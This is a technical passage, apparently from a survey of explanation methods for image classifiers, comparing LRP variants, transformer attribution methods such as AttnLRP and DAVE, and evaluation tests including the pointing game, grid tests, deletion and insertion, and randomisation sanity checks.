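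**The method rescales relevance wherever two activations are multiplied or added.** In the product $AV$, both factors are activations. If $o=a\,v$ has relevance 1, the ordinary rule gives 1 to $a$ and 1 to $v$, which doubles the total. Rescaling gives each one half. Skip connections add two activations, which may nearly cancel. With branches of 100 and −99, the ordinary rule turns a relevance of 1 into 100 and −99. Rescaling gives about 0.503 and 0.497, which keeps the numbers small but also makes the opposing branch appear to support the output.

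**Multiply by the gradient.** For each block $b$, the method multiplies the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights by the gradient of the target's output with respect to those weights. It sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix $I$ for the skip connection:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^+.$$

Suppose the class token's attention to a dog patch and a cat patch has relevance 0.3 and 0.2, whichever class is the target. For "dog", the gradients are 4 and −2, so the products are 1.2 and −0.4, and the method keeps 1.2 and sets −0.4 to 0. For "cat", the gradients are −1 and 3, so the products are −0.3 and 0.6, and the method sets −0.3 to 0 and keeps 0.6. All of the class discrimination in this example comes from the gradients.

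The method multiplies the matrices from the last block back to the first and takes the class token's row of the product. For "dog", the class token's row in the last block's matrix is 1 for the class token, 1.2 for the dog patch and 0 for the cat patch. If the dog patch's row one block earlier has a score of 0.3 for the cat patch, the cat patch receives $1.2\times0.3=0.36$ through the dog patch. These matrices are non-negative, like those in the convergence theorem for the z+ rule, but they differ for each target class, so the maps for different classes need not become alike.

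Chefer and colleagues tested this on ViT-Base with the ImageNet validation set. They masked pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, once with maps for the predicted class and once for the true class. "Partial LRP" uses only the relevance at the last attention layer.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better): predicted, true | Least relevant first (higher is better): predicted, true |
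|---|---|---|
| LRP | 41.94, 41.93 | 43.49, 43.49 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64, 19.64 | 50.49, 50.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06, 33.56 | 41.52, 42.02 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03, 16.04 | 54.16, 55.04 |

The two LRP versions score the same whichever class they explain, while the new method does better when it explains the true class. The gain is only about one point, as expected when the predicted and true classes are the same for most images. Replacing the gradient with the attention weights made the results for the predicted class only slightly worse (18.23 and 52.88), probably because most ImageNet pictures have one main object. Chefer and colleagues didn't report the altered version's results for the true class, which would have better tested what the gradient adds.

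The scores also depended on depth here. Using only the block nearest the output, instead of all blocks, gave 18.01 and 52.43, and using only a block near the input gave 27.33 and 37.42.

### Should relevance pass through the attention weights?

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, carry relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys as well as to the values. For softmax inputs $x_i$ with outputs $s_i$, a first-order expansion gives

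$$R_i=x_i\Big(R'_i-s_i\sum_k R'_k\Big),$$

where $R'$ is the relevance arriving from above. With inputs 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If relevances of 3 and 1 arrive, the inputs receive 0.15 and −0.08, so nearly all of the 4 points disappear and the step does not conserve relevance. The small numbers make some sense, since the relevance was divided in almost the same ratio as the outputs, and only a departure from that ratio favours one input.

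The alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights $A$ and the LayerNorm statistics as constants and sends relevance only through the values. Attention then works like a linear layer with weights $A$. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares CP-LRP with AttnLRP.

Fixing the attention weights is simpler and more stable, but it can't explain why the network attended where it did. Suppose a collar makes the class token attend to the dog's face, and the collar's own value vector adds nothing to the score. A map computed with fixed attention weights gives the collar zero relevance, even though removing the collar could lower the score considerably. Achtibat and colleagues say AttnLRP is more faithful than existing methods on several language models and on vision transformers. Two methods from 2026 still fix the attention weights, and both succeed mainly at localisation.

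### The backward game on a transformer

*Playing the Network Backward*, which recast the alpha-beta rule as a two-player game, extends the game to transformers by using the fixed attention weights to determine how a walk moves between tokens. Using the full gradient through the attention block instead reduced the share of relevance inside the object's outline from 0.711 to 0.624.

The game also has a temperature $\tau$. Lowering it makes walks more likely to follow the largest contributions, which concentrates the map on the strongest routes. Each share in the alpha-beta rule becomes proportional to its original value raised to the power $1/\tau$. For example, two inputs with shares of 80% and 20% at $\tau=1$ have shares of 94% and 6% at $\tau=0.5$.

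The evaluation used ViT-B/16 and 565 ImageNet images with outlined objects. The researchers tuned each method's settings for localisation on 50 other images. Pixel flipping here measures the output that remains as the top-ranked pixels are removed, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Relevance inside the outline | Pointing game | Pixel flipping, first 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 |
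| Game at $\tau=1$ (alpha 2, beta 1) | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 |
| LRP with the gamma rule | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 |

Tuning the game for localisation raised the share inside the outline by 0.2 but made pixel flipping worse. Tuning it for faithfulness instead improved pixel flipping to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP and the gamma rule. The paper acknowledges this trade-off, noting that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network used but that lies outside the outline. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the tuned game also had the largest share inside the outline, while LRP rules did better at pixel flipping.

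The version at $\tau=1$ has another weakness. After the researchers replaced all the learned weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method they tested on ViT-B/16.

The evidence on class discrimination is only indirect, because the reported scores don't compare two targets on the same image. With the same settings, 0.459 of the game's relevance fell inside the target's outline on PASCAL VOC, against 0.413 for Chefer and colleagues' method. VOC images can contain several classes, so the higher score may partly reflect better separation between them.

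### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, begin by writing each transformer layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a bias: $F(X)=L(X)X+B$. The product rule then splits the gradient into two parts:

$$DF=L(X)+\big(DL(X)\big)X.$$

The first part is the operation the layer applies to this input, and the second is how that operation would change if the input changed. In the LayerNorm example, the first part is (0.5, −0.5) and the second is (−0.5, 0.5), so the full gradient is zero. DAVE keeps only the first part, which amounts to holding the attention weights, the LayerNorm statistics and the gates in the activation functions constant.

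The resulting maps still show grid patterns from the patches. To remove these patterns, DAVE repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees and with a little noise added. It then rotates the results back, averages them and multiplies the average by the original image.

Wróbel and colleagues tested class discrimination with 500 two-by-two grids of photographs from different classes. They made a map for each class and measured the share of positive relevance that fell in that class's photograph. A map that spread relevance evenly would score 25%.

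| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 37.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

DAVE leads on all four transformers, though narrowly on ViT-B and DINO. This result is better evidence of class discrimination than the game provides, because the image stays the same while the target changes. But about 34% to 49% of DAVE's positive relevance falls on the wrong photographs. B-cos transformers, which are designed so that their weights align with the input, reached 79.7% and 87.7% with their built-in explanations, so the network may matter more than the attribution rule.

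To test faithfulness, Wróbel and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first and recorded the target's probability, which fell most slowly under DAVE. This shows that the pixels DAVE ranks low are mostly unimportant, but not that its top-ranked pixels are the ones the network used. They also concede that the patterns DAVE averages away contribute to the network's overall behaviour. Removing these patterns makes the map easier to read, but may make it less useful to someone who wants to know everything that produced the score.

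The two papers rank the older methods differently. On ViT-B, Wróbel and colleagues found 80.8% of the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box with Chefer and colleagues' method and only 60.8% with AttnLRP. In *Playing the Network Backward*, which used outlines instead of boxes, AttnLRP was slightly ahead, 0.644 to 0.615. The settings may explain much of the reversal, since Wróbel and colleagues generally used the defaults, whereas *Playing the Network Backward* tuned every method it could.

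## What the pointing game and other localisation tests show

The disagreement over AttnLRP and the method of Chefer and colleagues is not unusual, because localisation scores depend heavily on which photographs the testers use, which classes they explain and which layer they take the map from. The pointing game, for example, has had different rules in different papers.

### The original rules

Zhang and colleagues first played the game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 validation images from MS COCO. COCO covers 80 kinds of object, and many of its photographs contain several. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and retrained only the output layer, treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

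In the pointing game, each class that annotators had marked in a photograph got its own map. A map scored a hit if its highest point lay inside the object's bounding box (on VOC) or outline (on COCO). Hit rates were averaged over classes, so rare classes counted as much as common ones.

A point up to 15 pixels outside the object still counted as a hit. Zhang and colleagues allowed this margin because Class Activation Mapping produced maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side. The margin makes small objects easier to hit, since it turns a 20-by-20-pixel object into a 50-by-50-pixel target with over six times the area. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the maps from the gradient, DeconvNet and LRP, which raised those scores slightly, and used separate images to choose a layer for each network.

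Photographers tend to put things in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image, without using the network, scores 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO. Zhang and colleagues also scored a subset of difficult images, which have a small target and at least one other class. On these, the centre scores 42.6% for VOC and 19.4% for COCO. On CNN-S, an improved version of AlexNet, LRP scored 68.1% on all VOC images and 41.3% on the difficult ones, both slightly below the centre baseline.

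Class discrimination affects scores more on the difficult subset. On GoogLeNet, adding contrast raised Excitation Backprop's score from 79.3% to 85.1% on all VOC images and from 60.4% to 72.3% on the difficult ones. Applying the same idea to DeconvNet raised its score on the difficult images from 49.4% to 67.7%. But the difficult images also have smaller targets, so a low score there may reflect poor precision instead of confusion between classes.

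### All labels or only the predicted ones

The original game tests explanations of every class in the photograph, whether or not the network recognised it. In the paper that introduced RSP, Nam and colleagues objected that explaining a label the network missed is likely to give a misleading result. They therefore reported scores for all labels and, separately, for only the labels the network predicted. They took every map except Grad-CAM's at the first convolutional layer. Each cell below gives the score on all images, then the score on the difficult subset.

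| Method | VOC, VGG-16, all labels | VOC, VGG-16, predicted labels | VOC, ResNet-50, all labels | COCO, VGG-16, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6%, 74.0% | 94.5%, 92.4% | 90.3%, 82.3% | 54.2%, 49.0% |
| RSP | 84.9%, 71.2% | 94.6%, 90.3% | 85.9%, 74.9% | 54.0%, 47.9% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 76.6%, 63.4% | 85.6%, 78.4% | 85.7%, 74.1% | 47.2%, 41.7% |
| Gradient | 76.2%, 56.8% | 85.8%, 71.6% | 72.3%, 56.8% | 35.5%, 28.9% |
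| Guided Backprop | 75.8%, 53.0% | 88.0%, 78.4% | 77.1%, 59.4% | 36.5%, 28.8% |

Guided Backprop's maps hardly change with the class, but it still scores 75.8% on the full VOC set, less than one point below contrastive Excitation Backprop. Most of these images have one dominant object, so a single map of that object is enough to score well. A score in the seventies on the full set is therefore not evidence of class discrimination, especially since always pointing to the image centre scores almost 70%. On the difficult images, contrastive Excitation Backprop leads Guided Backprop by 10 points.

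That lead disappears when only the predicted labels count. Both methods then score 78.4% on the difficult images, and Guided Backprop is ahead on the full set. One likely reason is that the network often recognises only one of the objects. Suppose a photograph shows a large person and a small dog, and the network predicts only "person". A map that always highlights the person gets one hit out of two when all labels count, but one out of one when only predicted labels do. Leaving out the labels the network missed makes the test fairer to the attribution methods, but it removes many of the trials that need class discrimination.

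The effect is large on COCO, where the scores of RSP and Grad-CAM rise from about 54% to 72.5% and 72.7% respectively. Some of the misses when all labels were tested probably came from objects the network never recognised. The predicted objects may also be larger and easier to hit.

RSP comes close to Grad-CAM on VGG-16 but not on ResNet-50. The contrastive version of RSP scores higher than plain RSP on ResNet-50, with 89.1% and 77.7%, but lower on VGG-16, with 78.5% and 62.7%.

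### The layer matters as much as the rule

Taking maps at the first layer puts several of the methods competing with RSP at a disadvantage. Rebuffi and colleagues' scores at the best depth show the size of this disadvantage on the difficult VOC images. Their Grad-CAM scores match those in the RSP comparison exactly, so their other scores should be comparable too.

| Method | VGG-16: first layer | VGG-16: best depth | ResNet-50: first layer | ResNet-50: best depth |
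|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 56.8% | 66.4% | 56.8% | 70.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 53.0% | 53.0% | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| Excitation Backprop | 52.0% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 63.4% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 82.2% |
| RSP | 71.2% | – | 74.9% | – |

At its best depth, contrastive Excitation Backprop beats both versions of RSP on ResNet-50, but it does not beat the standard version on VGG-16. Choosing the depths on the test images may have inflated these scores, but that is unlikely to explain gains of 8 to 13 points.

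The first-layer comparison is still the right one for a user who needs pixel-level detail. It supports the claim that RSP locates objects better than most other methods that propagate to the first layer. It doesn't show that RSP separates classes better in general, because much of what the other methods lost in the lower layers was precision. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) includes a setting that compares methods at identical layers.

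Gradient Hedging, which Nam and Lee later renamed Attribution Equilibrium, did better than RSP in their 2022 paper. With all labels on VOC, it scored 87.8% and 75.8% on VGG-16, slightly above Grad-CAM, and 89.7% and 79.7% on ResNet-50, slightly below Grad-CAM. On COCO with VGG-16, it scored 55.3% and 49.8%, about a point above Grad-CAM. A map propagated back to the input pixels can therefore locate objects about as accurately as one that stops at a late layer.

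In their comparison, scores also depended heavily on the network. Attribution-guided factorisation scored 82.4% on VGG-16 but only 64.5% on ResNet-50, below the image-centre baseline. Contrastive LRP scored higher on ResNet-50 (85.2%) than on VGG-16 (71.9%). Although it was designed to tell classes apart, it scored 52.1% on the difficult images with VGG-16, lower than Guided Backprop.

### From one point to the whole map

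The pointing game uses only a map's highest point. Gu and colleagues extended it in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* because pointing at the centre does surprisingly well on ImageNet too. They kept a map's highest values until these made up a chosen percentage of its energy (the sum of all its values), and counted a hit if the area they kept lay inside the target's box. Keeping more energy makes a hit harder.

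On AlexNet and VGG16, both forms of CLRP did much better than LRP at every percentage. On VGG16, the two forms did about equally well, but Guided Backprop beat both at high thresholds, which leave only the strongest pixels. Guided Backprop also did best on VGG16 in the patch-masking tests.

Iwana and colleagues ran a similar pointing game with SGLRP, but their formula defines energy as the number of pixels above the threshold divided by the number of positive pixels. In a map with the values 8, 1 and 1, the top pixel holds 80% of the energy if energy is measured by summing pixel values, but 33% by their formula. On VGG16, SGLRP was the most accurate of the LRP-based methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than SGLRP at energy levels below 67% and less accurate at higher levels.

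Iwana and colleagues describe the score as the share of the remaining pixels that fall inside the box. This seems inconsistent with their random baseline, which scored almost zero. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' ImageNet test, a uniform map put 55% of its relevance inside the box, so random pixels should score far above zero. Perhaps Iwana and colleagues counted a hit only when every remaining pixel was inside the box.

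Energy tests also favour sparse maps. The clipping in CLRP and SGLRP sets much of the background to zero, while the z+ rule leaves small positive values almost everywhere. At high energy levels those small values count against LRP, so some of the contrastive methods' lead may come from the clipping rather than from better separation of the classes.

### Overlap with the whole object

Overlap measures such as mIoU compare the area a map highlights with the whole object. Suppose a dog's box covers 40% of a photograph. A map that highlights only the dog's face, covering 10% of the photograph, scores 25%, while one that highlights the entire photograph scores 40%. So if the network used the face, the map that correctly shows this can score lower.

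Nam and colleagues measured the overlap between positive relevance and bounding boxes on VOC. With all labels on VGG-16, RSP scored 51%, Grad-CAM 43% and contrastive Excitation Backprop 38%. RSP pushes weak relevance below zero, so a threshold of zero suits it much better than the others. When they counted only pixels above the mean positive value, RSP still scored 51%, but Grad-CAM rose to 49% and contrastive Excitation Backprop to 45%. Guided Backprop also reached 49%. With this second threshold, scores varied more on the difficult images, where RSP scored 54%, contrastive Excitation Backprop 50%, Grad-CAM 48% and Guided Backprop 43%.

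Contrast greatly improves results in the pointing game, but it can worsen them when the test requires locating the whole object. Zhang and colleagues used GoogLeNet maps to draw boxes around the dominant objects in ImageNet photographs, and counted an error if the overlap with the true box was below 50%. The error rate was 38.7% for Excitation Backprop and 57.0% for its contrastive version. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object.

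They found a milder version of this in a test of matching phrases from captions to image regions. The top-ranked region was right for 28.5% of phrases with the ordinary map and 26.2% with the contrastive one. For regions smaller than a quarter of the image, the contrastive map did better, with 21.2% right compared with 15.0% for the ordinary map. So even within one paper, which method is better depends on the size of the target and how much of it a map has to cover.

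The overlap reported for RAP varies between papers. On the outlined ImageNet images, Nam and colleagues reported an mIoU of 62.23% when they introduced RAP, but the RSP paper reports 59.46% for RAP and 60.81% for RSP. RSP's lead of 1.35 points is about half the 2.77-point difference between the two RAP figures, and the original figure would have put RAP first. The RSP paper used pretrained PyTorch models, so a different model or implementation may explain the difference.

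RSP reached 64.51% after the researchers refined its mask with a conditional random field, which adjusts a mask to fit the edges in the image, so the score reflects the refinement as well as the map. Because RAP's maps ignore the class but do almost as well as RSP's, the test provides very little evidence about class discrimination.

Nam and Lee tested several class-specific methods on the same image collection, this time measuring overlap by average precision. Attribution-guided factorisation had the highest score on ResNet-50, at 0.622, although it had the lowest pointing-game score among the methods they tested on that network. Their own method scored only 0.559 but had the best outside-inside ratio, because it concentrates relevance on a small part of the object. They point out that different areas of an object are unlikely to matter equally to the network, and that nobody has a correct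 map of which areas matter.

Even the treatment of ties can change how methods rank in the pointing game. Quantus, a software library for evaluating attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the highest value lies on the object. LIME and KernelSHAP give a single score to each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may share the top score. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that these methods lost most of their advantage when one of the tied pixels was picked at random instead.

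The paper also averaged every map over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells, which brought the leading methods' scores closer together. On ViT-B/16, Chefer and colleagues' method had scored slightly higher than AttnLRP and LRP with the gamma rule under the usual scoring rule, but those two came out ahead after the averaging. Coarseness, as well as accuracy, can therefore raise a map's score.

### The restricted pointing game

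A method can do well in the pointing game because it separates classes or because it locates objects precisely. Khakzar and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by playing the game twice, with VGG-16, on VOC images that contain several classes. In the original game they made a map for every class present, while in the restricted game they made only the map for the network's highest-scoring class and compared it with every object in turn. If a method produces similar maps for all the classes in an image, its two scores will be nearly the same.

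| Method | Original | Restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1% | 48.9% | 25.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2% | 54.1% | 12.1 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 60.4% | 58.1% | 2.3 |
| Gradient | 52.7% | 45.1% | 7.6 |
| LRP, plain proportion | 51.1% | 44.2% | 6.9 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 50.6% | 50.0% | 0.6 |
| Guided Backprop | 48.7% | 47.5% | 1.2 |

(Grad-CAM++ is a variant that discards negative gradients before it averages them.)

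The last four methods score within four points of each other in the original game, but they differ when one map is used for every object. The gradient and plain-proportion LRP then lose about 7 points, while the z+ rule and Guided Backprop lose almost nothing. A score near 50% is about what one map would get on a photograph with two separate objects, because it can point at only one of them.

A large difference between the original and restricted scores is good evidence of useful class discrimination, but a small one may mean either that the maps are the same for every class or that they locate objects badly. When Khakzar and colleagues took Grad-CAM++ maps from the fourth block of VGG-16, the original score was 36.3% and the restricted score 37.1%. These maps did change with the class, since those for the highest- and lowest-scoring classes had a correlation of only 0.23, but the changes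 didn't help to locate the right object.

### Grids of photographs

Even photographs with several objects usually have a main one, so a method that ignores the class can still gain an advantage by highlighting it. The grid pointing game removes this advantage by stitching separate photographs together. One grid in *Greedy PIG* (2023) combined photographs of a sea snake and three breeds of dog. Gairola and colleagues used the grid pointing game in 2025, as did Wróbel and colleagues in 2026.

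If a method gives the same map for all four classes, the shares of positive relevance in the four target cells add up to 100% and average exactly 25%, however much of the relevance falls on one photograph. This is a much clearer baseline than on VOC, where a nearly fixed map scored 75.8%. The test also uses the whole map instead of one point.

Gairola and colleagues showed, with two equivalent classification layers, that a high grid score depends on more than the attribution rule. Comparisons between rules therefore need to use the same network with the same weights.

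Another difficulty is that the whole grid can influence every class score. In the Grad-CAM example with a dog on one side and a cat on the other, the cat's side supplied 5 of the dog logit's 12 points. If the two sides were separate photographs in a grid, an exact map would score only 58% (7 out of 12).

Rao and colleagues designed two variants that control where the evidence can come from. DiFull runs each photograph through the network's spatial layers separately and gives each one its own classification head. The score for a class can then depend only on its own photograph, so any relevance assigned to another cell must be wrong. DiPart is closer to how a network normally works, but only partly controls the flow of information. An extended version of the work, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), uses the same settings on two-by-two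 grids.

With separate heads, the dog logit in the example is 14 (10 from the fur channel and 4 from the dog channel), all of it from the dog photograph. The gradient for each channel is 1 in the dog's cell and 0 in the cat's, so Grad-CAM applied to the full grid weights both channels by the average, one half. It then assigns 7 points to the dog photograph and 5 to the cat photograph. This is the same map as before, but the 5 points are now an error because the cat photograph can't affect the dog's score. A method that keeps a separate gradient for every position would not make this error.

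DiFull strictly tests whether relevance goes to pixels that could have affected the class score, but it may be a weak test of class discrimination. A backward pass follows the network's connections, and in DiFull the classification head for "dog" has no connection to the other photographs. The z+ rule would therefore place all the relevance for "dog" in the correct cell and earn a perfect score, although its maps for "dog" and "cat" on an ordinary photograph are almost identical. The ordinary grid game exposes this problem better because every class score in it depends on all the cells.

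### When the network uses the background

The main objection to localisation tests is that a network may recognise an object by something outside it. Zhang and colleagues show two examples among their typical failures. In one, the map highlighted a faucet because faucets often appear with sinks, and in the other, the network similarly confused skis with ski poles. They write that the network's attention "falsely focuses on the faucet", but if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was correct and should not have counted as a miss in the pointing game.

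Elsewhere in the paper they interpret the same kind of result quite differently. For a network trained on tagged photographs from the web, the attribution map for "father" mostly highlighted the child. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to associate fathers closely with the presence of a child. That reading seems right, and it would apply equally well to the sink.

The objection matters most when the scores are high. If a network relies on context for one label in ten, a perfectly faithful method could score no more than 90%, while a method that always found the object would score 100%. Gradient Hedging, Grad-CAM and RSP scored between 84.9% and 87.8% on VOC with VGG-16, and differences this small can't show which of them is the most faithful. Context is a much less convincing explanation for why Guided Backprop scored 21 points below Grad-CAM on the difficult images, since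 Guided Backprop's maps barely respond to the class.

Localisation tests are worth running because finding objects is useful in itself. Zhang and colleagues presented the pointing game as a comparison of spatial selectiveness, and researchers use attribution maps as a starting point for training segmentation systems without examples of outlined objects. But this usefulness does not make a high score evidence of a correct explanation.

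They can also argue that networks mostly do use the object, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues' covering experiment suggested. The pointing game then has an advantage over overlap measures, because one point on a dog's face counts as a hit even if the network ignored the rest of the dog. But the experiment supports their argument only on average, and users often turn to these maps because they suspect that a particular prediction depends on the background.

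Scoring only the predicted labels doesn't answer the objection. It removes the objects that the network failed to recognise, but a network can predict "boat" correctly because of the water.

Grid tests deal best with relevance that falls on an object's background. Each photograph in the grid keeps its background, so relevance on the water around a boat falls in the boat's cell and counts as correct. The test penalises only relevance that falls on the other photographs. One drawback is that networks rarely see four unrelated photographs side by side in training. A method that separates a sea snake from three dogs in a grid may also still fail to separate a sink from the faucet above it.

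## Whether the maps report what the network used

Covering the faucet in a photograph of a sink and rerunning the network would show whether it recognises sinks by their faucets. Perturbation tests apply this idea to whole maps and don't need anyone to mark where the objects are.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests remove pixels from an image, starting with the most relevant. Insertion tests add them in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so the output rises quickly if the map is good.

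In the small dog-cat-car network, removing $h_1$ lowers the dog logit most, but removing $h_2$ lowers dog's probability most. The table shows both measures as the neurons are removed one by one, in the order given by each of two maps, until none remain. The z+ map ranks the neurons $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$, and the map of the margin between dog and cat ranks them $h_2$, $h_1$, $h_3$. Each cell gives the dog logit and then dog's probability.

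| Neurons removed or inserted | Deletion, z+ order | Deletion, margin order | Insertion, z+ order | Insertion, margin order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12, 73% | 12, 73% | 0, 33% | 0, 33% |
| one | 2, 47% | 10, 27% | 10, 73% | 2, 79% |
| two | 0, 11% | 0, 11% | 12, 95% | 12, 95% |
| all three | 0, 33% | 0, 33% | 12, 73% | 12, 73% |

The z+ map wins both tests when the tester records the logit, and the margin map wins both when the tester records the probability, though only by 79% to 73% under insertion. Either output can be recorded, provided it is the one the map explains. A logit map's poor result on the probability is therefore not evidence that it misrepresents the logit.

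The probability also changes oddly near the ends of the curves. Removing the last neuron raises the probability of dog from 11% to 33%, because the network then gives all three classes equal probability. The area under a long curve therefore depends partly on how the network responds to nearly empty images.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree about the same pixels, because deletion measures whether the pixels are necessary for the output and insertion measures whether they are sufficient. Suppose a network gives "dog" a logit of 10 when the image shows the dog's face, its body or both. Deleting the face leaves the logit at 10, while inserting the face alone raises it to 10.

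### What unnatural images do to the network

Every deletion test must replace the missing pixels with something, such as black, an average colour or a blurred copy, and the resulting image is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be responding to the unfamiliar image. The choice of filler also affects the results. RAP's lead in pixel removal shrank or vanished when the test blended in neighbouring pixels instead of using zeros.

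Nam and Lee argue that the arrangement of the erased pixels matters too, because networks are more vulnerable to scattered noise than to changes in one cohesive area, which they link to adversarial attacks. In their guenon example, only the scattered erasures changed the prediction, to "stingray" when LRP selected the pixels and to "shower cap" when they were random. In another example, erasing the area of a bee eater (a small bird) made the network predict "grey owl". They suggest that a change of colour or the outline of an erased region can itself become a feature.

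The claim about scattered noise is based on only a few pictures, but it would explain why a random map did as well as some real methods in Zimmermann and Loho's pixel-flipping test.

Nam and Lee instead tested insertion. They placed the most relevant pixels of each ImageNet validation image, from 1% up to 20% in steps of 1%, in a blank image to which they applied a Gaussian filter, then recorded the network's accuracy. On both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, accuracy rose faster with Gradient Hedging than with the existing methods. They show these results only as graphs.

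The insertion test probably favours compact maps as much as deletion favours scattered ones. A block of pixels around a monkey's face is still recognisable as a face, but the same number of pixels scattered over the image is not. Gradient Hedging concentrates its positive relevance on a small area by design, so it should do well at insertion whether or not the network relied mainly on that area. The partly filled image is also no more natural than one with holes. Averaging every map over the same blocks before ranking would be fairer, because all methods would then insert equally compact regions.

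### Randomising the network instead of the image

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image fixed and replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. They reasoned that if a map depends on what the network has learned, this should change the map. In the cascading version of this randomisation test, they reinitialised the top layer, then the next one down as well, and so on to the bottom, comparing each new map with the original. In another version, they reinitialised a single layer and kept the rest.

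They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks' predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only have memorised the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed on any network or dataset, even after Adebayo and colleagues reinitialised every layer. The Guided Backprop maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no learned weights. With shuffled labels, Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly but still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

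For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, randomising the network's weights changed the signed relevance values more than their absolute values. Suppose two inputs have values 10 and 1 and weights 0.5 and 0.8, so they receive relevance 5 and 0.8. With random weights of −0.3 and 0.6, they receive −3 and 0.6. The first input still stands out if we ignore the signs, because its value is so much larger. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect on Inception v3. After they had randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in the maps, and the absolute values were still rank-correlated with those in the original maps. The correlation of signed values fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

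The first step of the cascade resembles a test of class discrimination. Reinitialising the last layer gives the target class random weights, which is much like asking for the map of a class that the network never learned. A method that gives nearly the same map for every class will therefore fail at this step. Sixt and colleagues tested for the same weakness using random starting vectors.

Nam and colleagues ran the cascade on VGG-16 to check RSP, and Nam and Lee did the same for Gradient Hedging. Both groups judged the change by eye from pictures of the maps, and described the new maps as extremely distorted or severely altered. This is expected because both methods start from a gradient that passes through the classification layers, so random weights there spoil the starting map.

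Once the starting map has changed, though, the rest of the cascade can't show whether the lower layers' weights affect the map. This matters for RSP because its published equations seem to leave the learned weights out of the propagation through most of those layers.

### Why a faithful map might fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test and perturbation tests rank attribution methods very differently. Five of the six had also written the original LRP paper, so they had an interest in the outcome.

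They ran the perturbation and randomisation tests on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. For the perturbation test, they took the 30 patches with the highest average relevance, replaced them one at a time with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded the softmax score. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation test, Guided Backprop did worse than all three.

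Part of their explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. It often measures the likeness of two maps by structural similarity, which contains the covariance between them. Binder and colleagues proved that when negative covariance is ruled out, a map that is unrelated to the other one minimises the expected score, and that this minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}.$$

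Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, and $C_2$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and a constant of 0.001, the limit is about 0.01, compared with 1 for identical maps. Pure noise, drawn afresh each time, would therefore score almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks pass partly because they behave rather like noise.

Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, random layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should assign the grass no relevance before or after randomisation. In a VGG-16 with random weights from layer 12 up, LRP maps still showed grass and the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

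Skip connections preserve even more of the signal, because it can bypass a damaged layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the network's output had not changed much either.

Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence. Suppose ten strong neurons and ten weak ones, each a tenth as active, feed a neuron through random weights. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's is at least as large only about 3% of the time. With 1,000 weak neurons, the figure rises to 25%, so a larger number of neurons can make up for weaker activity. The same dominance of active neurons makes z+ maps look alike. Binder and colleagues treat it as a property of the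 network that a map should reflect.

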